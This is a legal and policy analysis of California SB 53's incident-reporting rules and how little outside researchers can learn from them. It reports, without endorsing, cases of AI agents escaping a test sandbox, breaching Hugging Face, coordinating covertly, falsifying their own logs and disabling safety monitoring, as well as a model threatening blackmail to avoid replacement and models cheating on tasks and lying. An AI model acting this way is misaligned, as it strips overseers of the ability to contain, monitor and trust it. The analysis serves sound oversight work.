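# California SB 53: critical safety incident reports and whether outside researchers can use them

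## What SB 53 requires and who needs the information

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report certain dangerous events to the state. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American state law on frontier AI safety. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, notes that New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks.

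SB 53 requires developers to publish some information on their own websites and submit the rest to the state in confidence. The confidential information includes reports of actual incidents. Outside researchers trying to judge how dangerous AI has become have few other sources of such evidence.

### Which models and companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

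A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore count as large if its parent company has enough revenue. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

The danger the law addresses is narrower than the ordinary sense of "AI risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

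- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A theft of $200 million by an unsupervised AI agent would not reach the threshold. A fall in a company's share price, however steep, does not count as property damage. The statute also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. These limits affect what a developer must report, because the term "critical safety incident", which covers the four kinds of reportable event, partly depends on this definition.

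### From a veto to "trust but verify"

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that passed the Legislature but did not become law. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco carried both. According to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, required outside auditors and the ability to shut a model down, and imposed fines that began at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

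Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. But he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

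On the day of the veto, Governor Newsom asked three academics for advice (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024): Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who then led the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group finished in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described an industry with "systemic opacity in key areas" and proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems and safety practices, and others could check it through independent evaluations, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harms that appear once models are in use.

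Wiener then rebuilt SB 53, which had covered whistleblowers and public computing, around these ideas. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes a version in which companies would publish redacted risk evaluations and report incidents to the Attorney General. Amendments made early that September in response to opponents narrowed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, limited some categories of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its own models from the public disclosures. Instead, the state would receive confidential summaries of these assessments.

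The bill that Newsom signed, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, relied more on trust than on verification. It also kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, the kind of measure he had criticised, although from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change it. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three leaders of the working group carefully wrote that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

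The state has since begun to fill the gap. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) then requested advice on a wider definition of critical safety incidents. The recommendations he received in November include expanded incident reporting and compulsory independent oversight, according to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). None of them is law yet.

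### What developers publish

SB 53 makes two kinds of document public. One is the frontier AI framework, which every large frontier developer must post. It describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, whether it brings in third parties, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The law sets no standard for how good these practices must be, but it requires the company to follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer that does not for up to $1 million per violation. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

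The second document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must provide mostly basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from either document, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

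Outside readers can learn a good deal from these documents about a company's plans and the models it has released, but much less about models it uses only internally or about incidents. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties, so a model kept inside the company doesn't require one, however capable it is and however heavily staff rely on it. Neither document has to describe anything that went wrong, although a framework must describe how the company would respond to an incident.

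### What goes to the state in confidence

The state receives information on those two subjects through three confidential channels. Two of them lead to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's lead homeland security agency, which most Californians know for its response to wildfires and earthquakes. Cal OES had some responsibility for AI before SB 53. A law Newsom signed in 2024 directs it to study the threats that generative AI poses to power, water and other critical infrastructure.

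Within the agency, the work falls to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a joint effort with the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities*. The center is the state's cyberattack response team and also runs the secure portal for SB 53. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page explains that developers and members of the public can file incident reports through the portal. Large developers can also use it to file their internal-use summaries, which periodically report their conclusions about catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

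The third stream goes to the Attorney General instead of Cal OES. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report their company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them.

| Stream | Who files, and with whom | How often | What comes out |
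|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Frontier developers (compulsory) and members of the public (voluntary), with Cal OES | Developers: within 15 days of discovering an incident | A yearly anonymized and aggregated report by Cal OES, from 2027 |
| Internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers, with Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | No report required |
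| Employee reports | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, with the Attorney General | Whenever an employee has cause | A separate yearly anonymized and aggregated report by the Attorney General, from 2027 |

All three are exempt from the Public Records Act, the California law that lets anyone request documents from state and local agencies. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other appropriate state agencies, a list that does not include researchers. This is a little surprising because the cybersecurity center that receives the reports has a general mission that includes coordinating information exchange with universities and nongovernmental organisations, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 has no provision extending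 that exchange to these reports.

### Who the outside assessors are

Outside assessors are groups outside the companies and the California government that judge AI risks from evidence. The best known write the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries worked on the January 2025 edition. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI with a similar task. National bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models for their own governments. Outside assessors also include independent evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Transluce, and academics in computer science, law and public policy.

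Some of these people have joined the institutions they study. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Cal OES, and an adviser on the paper has gone to OpenAI. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, is now at Anthropic. People who make such moves may well see the confidential documents, but they can hardly publish an independent assessment of them.

Without a developer's help, outsiders can test any model that is on sale, and many do. They cannot observe how a model behaves inside the company before its release, or read the company's logs from the day a model got around its restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that developers have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks, and they wanted both policymakers and "external experts" to have access to it. Their cautionary example was the tobacco industry, which concealed what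 it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

The dependence is greatest where experts disagree most. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the dispute over rogue or deceptive AI partly to the small, though growing, body of evidence. Its examples came from tests and experiments. In one, a model that faced replacement threatened to blackmail an engineer; in another, a model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. A sceptic can fairly answer that researchers designed these situations to bring out such behaviour. Records of unprovoked behaviour in ordinary use would be stronger evidence for either side, and critical safety incident reports are meant to provide them.

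So far the public has learned of serious incidents through other routes. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists disclosures by AI companies, by firms that AI agents broke into and by government evaluators, as well as independent research. In one of the cases, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report.

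### Whom the law is meant to inform

In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature says the purpose is to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems. It also calls for compulsory, standardised reporting that gives "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. The end of the act gives the justification for secrecy that the state constitution requires whenever a law limits access to public records. There, the Legislature found that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if it became public.

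That worry is reasonable. A report that explains how a model got past its developer's monitoring could show someone how to make it happen again, and a company that expects its report to be published has a reason to put as little in it as possible. But the finding covers whole categories of document, without separating technical details that would help an attacker from the basic fact that an incident took place on a certain date with a certain kind of model.

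The act can be read as giving the public the frameworks and transparency reports and the government everything else. The finding on critical safety incidents supports this reading, since it mentions only the government and public authorities. On that reading, outside assessors were never meant to see incident evidence, and the law is working as designed. But this is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's endorsement of the working group's principles, because the group wanted outside experts to be able to use what the companies know. The statute requires only one product from the incident reports, a yearly report that Cal OES sends to the Legislature and the governor. How much an outside assessor could learn from it depends first on which events developers report.

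## Judging whether an event must be reported

The developer first decides whether an event must be reported. Its staff compare the event with SB 53's short definition of a critical safety incident, and they have to tell Cal OES only if they conclude that it fits. Members of the public may also file reports, but they rarely know what happens inside a company, so most of what the state hears about depends on how developers interpret the definition.

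### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of event that count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A thief with a copy can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
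- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if the manner of it demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm, but in different amounts. One injured person is enough if the cause was interference with the weights or a loss of control. For a catastrophic risk, the natural reading is that the harm must reach the scale in that term's definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reads the definition that way and notes that governments would probably like to know before mass harm occurs. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, SB 53 would not require the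 developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result.

People who work with this definition sometimes misstate it. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that committee, told a hearing on 10 August that a loss of control had to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A loss of control in fact qualifies if it causes one injury, and the threshold she gave is the one for catastrophic risk. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's background paper for the same hearing, listed only incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception of the developer, which is the only kind of event that a company must report before anyone gets hurt.

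### A test in six questions

A reader can apply the definition to any event by asking these questions in order:

1. Did the event involve a frontier model? If the model's training took 10^26 operations or fewer, the law encourages a report but does not require one.
2. Did anyone die or suffer bodily injury because of unauthorised access to the weights or a loss of control? If so, the developer must report.
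3. Did a catastrophic risk materialise, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage? If so, the developer must report.
4. If there was no such harm, did the model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring? If not, the developer need not report.
5. Did the deception happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it? If not, the developer need not report.
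6. Did the model act in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk? If so, the developer must report. If not, it need not.

An event involving a frontier model must be reported if it causes harm of a listed kind. If it causes no such harm, it must be reported when the answers to the questions about deception, evaluation and risk are all yes.

Model size has already affected what a developer must report. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its old test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. Kyla Guru, an Anthropic policy manager, told the August hearing that one of these models was not a frontier model. Anthropic would have had no duty to report that model's conduct, whatever it had done, and Guru suggested that legislators reconsider the computing threshold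 for this reason.

The act does not define several of the terms, including "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques". John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the hearing that loss of control has both technical and legal meanings. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether the model was still pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. By the first test, a model that breaks into another company to finish its assigned task might still count as under control, although most people would not describe it that way.

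SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains a second definition of "critical safety incident". Under that definition, interference with a model's weights counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property", even if nobody is hurt. The chapter also covers all foundation models, not only frontier models. The act's main chapter treats intangible things as property. If the same meaning applies in the whistleblower chapter, almost any theft of weights would qualify, because the weights are valuable property.

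The wider definition has a modest practical effect. It extends whistleblower protections to more employees but doesn't expand what their employer must report. For example, an engineer could be protected because her job is to prevent thefts that count as critical safety incidents under the wider definition, even though her company wouldn't have to report those thefts to the state.

### What the models did at Hugging Face

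The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented event for trying out the test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of problems so difficult that its creators suspected some were impossible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks, so that it could measure their ability accurately. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only way out was through an internal service that fetched software packages.

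The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and then, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. The California Assembly's paper puts the campaign at about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July and says it extended to accounts on several other online services. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now on sale. The other, which led the campaign, was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally.

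OpenAI let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' records, and the evidence came out in late August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported the groups' finding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The groups found that the agents could already manufacture answers to any problem, but wanted to do so without the scorer detecting it. Early accounts had explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

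The agents worked together. About 1,200 of them had turned an OpenAI file-sharing system into an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. They also ran a large project to alter the logs of their own actions. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[BIG], often coordinated this work and assigned the tasks.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

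The answer to the first question is yes, since both models were frontier models, but the answer to both questions about harm is no. Nobody died or was injured. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI had found no evidence that its own customers' data had leaked, or that the agents had gained broad access to the data of Hugging Face's customers, and nobody has suggested losses anywhere near $1 billion. Without such harm, how completely OpenAI lost control makes no difference, and whether the event must be reported depends on the question about deception.

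In their July analysis, Arnold and Llerena said the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they had got around its restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen information. But they also thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Nothing public at that point showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August findings fill much of that gap, because they show that agents rewrote the records of their own conduct, which is a way of hiding it.

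The purpose of the deception is harder to judge. The deception must be directed against the developer and must serve to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". The agents tampered with their logs mainly to fool a scorer, which measures a model but does not restrain it. They did subvert a control when they left the sandbox, but they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving someone. It is therefore unclear whether their deception served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

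OpenAI's lawyers could rely heavily on that distinction. An opponent could answer that a company's staff use the same logs to see what its agents have done, so falsifying them undermines monitoring whatever the motive. There is little published evidence on this point. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood agreed at OpenAI's request not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were.

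The published accounts disagree about the next condition. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", which would mean the event did not have to be reported. But the statute excludes deception only in the context of "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. ExploitGym tests hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the exclusion arguably does not apply because, as far as they knew, an attack on a real company was not an anticipated part of the test, let alone its aim. KQED's own account supports them, since it says OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment.

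An earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos model, also described by KQED, would fit the exclusion better. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Any deception the model used to break out would have been what the researcher was looking for. But Mythos then built its own route to the wider internet, and it is much less obvious that the test was designed to elicit that.

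The exclusion is also limited to deception. A test that injured someone through a loss of control would be reportable no matter how carefully the developer had designed it, although Mission Local described reportable incidents in general as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

The remaining requirement is risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. A model that can hack by itself can do more damage, but the same is true of most improvements in capability. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident, which caused no injuries and little financial loss, was far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute. Lindsay gave the hearing another reason for less concern. Three unusual conditions had coincided: the improvised channel between agents, a highly persistent internal model, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. He said these did not represent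 how OpenAI normally deploys its models.

Lindsay's point matters less than it may seem, because catastrophic risk in SB 53 includes risk from a developer's development, storage and use of a model, so a danger that exists only inside the laboratory still counts. The conduct also fits the statute's list, which includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control. Only the scale was missing, but the condition concerns what the model's behaviour reveals about the risk of a catastrophe rather than how much harm it has already done.

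A lot then depends on the baseline, which the Legislature did not specify. The incident may have revealed little beyond the hacking ability that OpenAI already expected of these models, but it revealed a great deal compared with what the company believed about its ability to contain them. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that the company did not learn until about a week later that its own agents had breached Hugging Face.

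Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The case for a duty has since become stronger because of the altered logs. Under the act, courts should also construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and one purpose listed in its findings is to let the government respond when dangerous new capabilities emerge. A careful lawyer could still advise either way. Since a report is short and confidential, a cautious company might have filed one anyway.

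### The answer from Cal OES

Cal OES judged that no report was due. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, the agency's deputy director for homeland security, whether any reports had come in through the new portal. Without answering yes or no, Snow said the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

He did not explain which part of the threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them: a computing threshold, a spending threshold, and death or injury to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Snow did not correct her. Nobody in the exchange mentioned deception of the developer, although it was the only kind of incident that could have applied. The agency may well have considered it in private and found one of the conditions missing, but if so, the public has not heard which one.

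This was also more than two weeks before the evidence of altered logs came out. When Mission Local asked again in September, a spokesperson replied that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but the spokesperson did not address whether agents falsifying their own records met the definition of a critical safety incident.

Cal OES's interpretation is not final. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to report, and a court would then have to interpret the definition. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, according to Mission Local. Until he or a court takes a different view, other developers have good reason to treat Snow's remark as guidance. If a breach by hundreds of coordinating agents did not have to be reported, a company that discovers something smaller will probably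 not worry much about its duty to report.

### Two other cases from 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

There are no reports of injury or catastrophic damage, so only deception could make the breach reportable, and breaking into a government's system does not in itself deceive OpenAI. Unless the agent also deceived the company to escape its control or monitoring, OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to California. Even a large leak of medical records would not change this, because a loss of privacy is not a bodily injury. Mission Local reached the same conclusion about an incident in May, in which OpenAI agents hijacked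 a German website.

The other case comes closer to the definition. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had twice weakened its internal safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents were doing routine repair and migration jobs, so the exclusion for evaluations does not apply. The agents also interfered with the monitoring that OpenAI actually uses to catch misbehaviour, so the question of whether a scorer counts as monitoring does not arise.

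Deception is the weakest part of the case for reporting. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and decided that their instructions allowed removing or silencing them. They badly misread their instructions, but that isn't deception. The false denial came afterwards, and the agent made it to "the user". If the user was an OpenAI employee, the agent lied to the developer, and a lie that keeps people from noticing a disabled monitor does help to subvert monitoring. A strict reader would object that the agent had already disabled the monitor without using deception.

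It is also unclear whether the behaviour meets the risk condition. OpenAI thinks it could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but admits it has no satisfying explanation yet. An agent that switches off an alarm to finish a coding task poses a different kind of danger from one that does so to escape notice, but the two can look the same from outside.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported either October case to Cal OES. ABC News mentions no report to the state, and neither OpenAI nor Cal OES appears to have said publicly whether one was made.

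### The argument over the threshold

There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold, because every report takes time to write and read. If most reports describe trivial failures, officials will start to skim them, and companies may treat reporting as a formality. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft described the bill as taking a "light-touch approach" and incident reporting as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". That draft set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 deaths, so the final law is stricter in this respect.

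Trivial failures are common. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If developers had to report every deception of this sort, Cal OES would be overwhelmed and would learn little that researchers had not already published.

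But the threshold in SB 53 is far above that level, and it spares companies little work, because a report must contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. Arnold and Llerena argue that a high threshold suits onerous disclosures, while a duty this light could cover many more events. They also point out that if companies must report mainly after deaths or enormous damage, the government will receive reports of events it would have heard of anyway.

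The few available counts suggest that a middle course would not produce an overwhelming number of reports. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs after the Hugging Face incident and found three break-ins. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers six reports from OpenAI, which runs an enormous number of agents. The companies selected these incidents themselves and may have missed or left out a good deal. Still, a state agency could read several times as many reports without much difficulty.

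A more basic objection is that, under SB 53, a developer cannot know whether it must file a report until somebody has investigated whether the model deceived it or whether the model's behaviour points to a higher risk of catastrophe. Yet Arnold and Llerena note that the purpose of an incident report is to produce that kind of information. At Hugging Face, the evidence of deception came from outside researchers who had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. A company that investigated less thoroughly would have had less evidence that it had anything to report.

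Defenders of the present law can reply that the public learned of all these events without a compulsory report. Bauer-Kahan herself told Snow that OpenAI's voluntary account would probably be more useful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. She was probably right about that account, which ran to 37 pages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. Proposals to widen the definition are now before the governor.

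Voluntary disclosure, however, leaves out companies that choose to stay quiet, and companies that do disclose attract more scrutiny. By late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures; Meta followed within weeks. KQED observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

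## Filing an incident report

### When the 15 days begin

Under the act, a developer that concludes an event is reportable must tell Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. A developer that overlooks an incident for a year can therefore still report it on time. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 put the deadline at "within 15 days of the incident", which would be much stricter.

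Incidents sometimes go unnoticed for months. In his September executive order, the Governor of California wrote that AI agents had been hacking other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The tip was almost certainly not a critical safety incident, since it injured nobody and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. If it had been one, the 15-day reporting period would have started when Anthropic noticed the tip, about two months after the model sent it.

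The act does not define discovery. It could mean the point when a company's staff first notice something odd, or the point when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the breach of Hugging Face. In July the company learned that its agents were behind the breach, and the evidence that they had altered their logs became public in late August. If the event was reportable because of deception, the 15 days could have started on any of these dates.

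"Discovering" an incident ordinarily means learning that it happened, and a company should not be able to postpone its deadline by investigating slowly. But a company acting in good faith may need weeks to establish whether a model deceived it, and SB 53 sets no limit on how long that may take.

### What a report contains

The developer files through the secure portal that Cal OES runs for the act. SB 53 requires the form to cover four items:

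- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The last item is useful because transparency reports do not have to cover models used only inside the company. The act does not prevent Cal OES from adding questions to the form, but it is doubtful whether a developer would have to answer them.

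An invented example shows how little a complete report can contain. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to maintain its software. For eleven days, 40 copies of the model send false activity summaries to the company's monitoring system so that they can keep using computers they have been told to leave alone. The monitor raises no alarm. An engineer finds out by chance, while checking an unusually large computing bill, and old logs then show that an earlier version of the model had tried the same thing twice. The company could file this:

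| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Date | March 4, 2027 |
| Why the incident qualifies | A frontier model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its monitoring. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. |
| Description | AI agents performing software maintenance gave inaccurate information to an internal monitoring system. We have stopped the agents and are investigating. No one was injured. |
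| Internal use | Yes |

Every word of this is true. An official might object that the second answer repeats the statute instead of giving reasons, but the act does not say how much explanation is enough. A researcher who somehow obtained the report would still want to know:

- Which model was it, and do customers use it or a close relative?
- How many copies took part, and for how long?
- What were they trying to achieve?
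- Which safeguards were running, and why did they miss it?
- How did the company find out?
- Had anything like it happened before?
- How much similar work do the company's agents do without trouble?
- What has the company changed, and has it tested the change?
- Has anyone outside the company read the logs?

These details determine what anyone can do with a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including preventing repeats, finding new risks, evaluating safeguards and pricing insurance. The specimen would help with finding new risks, because it shows that a model in ordinary use has deceived its developer. It is nearly useless for the others. It omits the cause, which an engineer needs to prevent a repeat, and how much the agents are used, which an insurer needs to estimate how often such incidents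 happen.

A company can write more, but it has reasons not to. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Cal OES may also pass the report to other state agencies, possibly including the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53.

A short first report is still sensible, since few people fully understand a complicated incident after two weeks. The weakness is that SB 53 says a developer "may" amend its report if it learns more, but does not require it to. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident within 15 days of learning that its agents were responsible, it would have filed by early August, several weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. The act would not have required OpenAI to add those findings to its report.

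### The 24-hour rule

If a developer learns that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an authority suited to the emergency, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. If a model has helped someone make a nerve agent, for example, the police can do more on the first day than officials who read reports from a web portal. The act does not specify what the disclosure must contain, so a phone call would probably be enough.

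The rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it leaves out some emergencies. If thieves steal a model's weights and threaten to use them against a hospital's computers, SB 53 does not require the developer to warn anybody until someone is hurt, even if an attack is imminent.

The act also leaves unclear whether a developer that has warned the police must still report to Cal OES. The 15-day duty covers "any critical safety incident", but is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the two as alternatives, with a developer reporting to Cal OES within 15 days "or" to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the California Assembly analysis, the 15-day deadline similarly applies unless the threat is imminent.

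The better reading is that a developer that reports an incident under the 24-hour rule still owes Cal OES a report within 15 days. "Subject to" gives one rule priority over another only where they conflict, and these two don't, because a company can call the police today and file with Cal OES next week. The 24-hour rule also contains no wording that replaces the ordinary report. A company could reasonably argue that it owes no second report, since lawyers often use "subject to" to introduce an exception. If a court agreed, Cal OES might never hear about some of the most urgent incidents, because SB 53 does not require the police or any other authority to pass them on.

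### What Cal OES must do with a report

Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer files, but it can choose whether to review reports from members of the public. An employee of a company that an AI agent has broken into could use the portal, as could a researcher who catches a model deceiving its developer. They would have trouble answering the form's question about whether the incident involved internal use, and they have no right to a reply.

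SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and does not define what it involves. It also gives Cal OES no express power to demand logs, question employees or require a fuller account. In the findings that open *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature wrote that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". An official who received the specimen above could do little of this without asking the company for more information, and the act would let the company decline.

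Companies may well cooperate. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August hearing that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing so. But both companies had already disclosed their incidents publicly, and a company that had told only Cal OES would have more to lose by answering questions.

Cal OES was still working out its procedures that month, seven months after the law took effect. According to the CalMatters transcript, Snow said the agency's cybersecurity center was establishing standard operating procedures so that the state would have clear response options and the right agencies involved. In November, Singer and colleagues included how to triage incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years.

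### Reporting under a federal rule instead

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's once Cal OES designates it by regulation. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to SB 53's reporting requirements or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, and it does not have to require reports to California.

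To use this route, a developer declares its intention to Cal OES. It then counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose to follow it. The developer can later withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must revoke the federal standard's designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

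Cal OES does not appear to have designated a federal alternative so far. Its page on the act directs developers to the state portal and doesn't mention any other option. There was little to designate in August, when Snow told the hearing that the federal government had yet to produce a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk.

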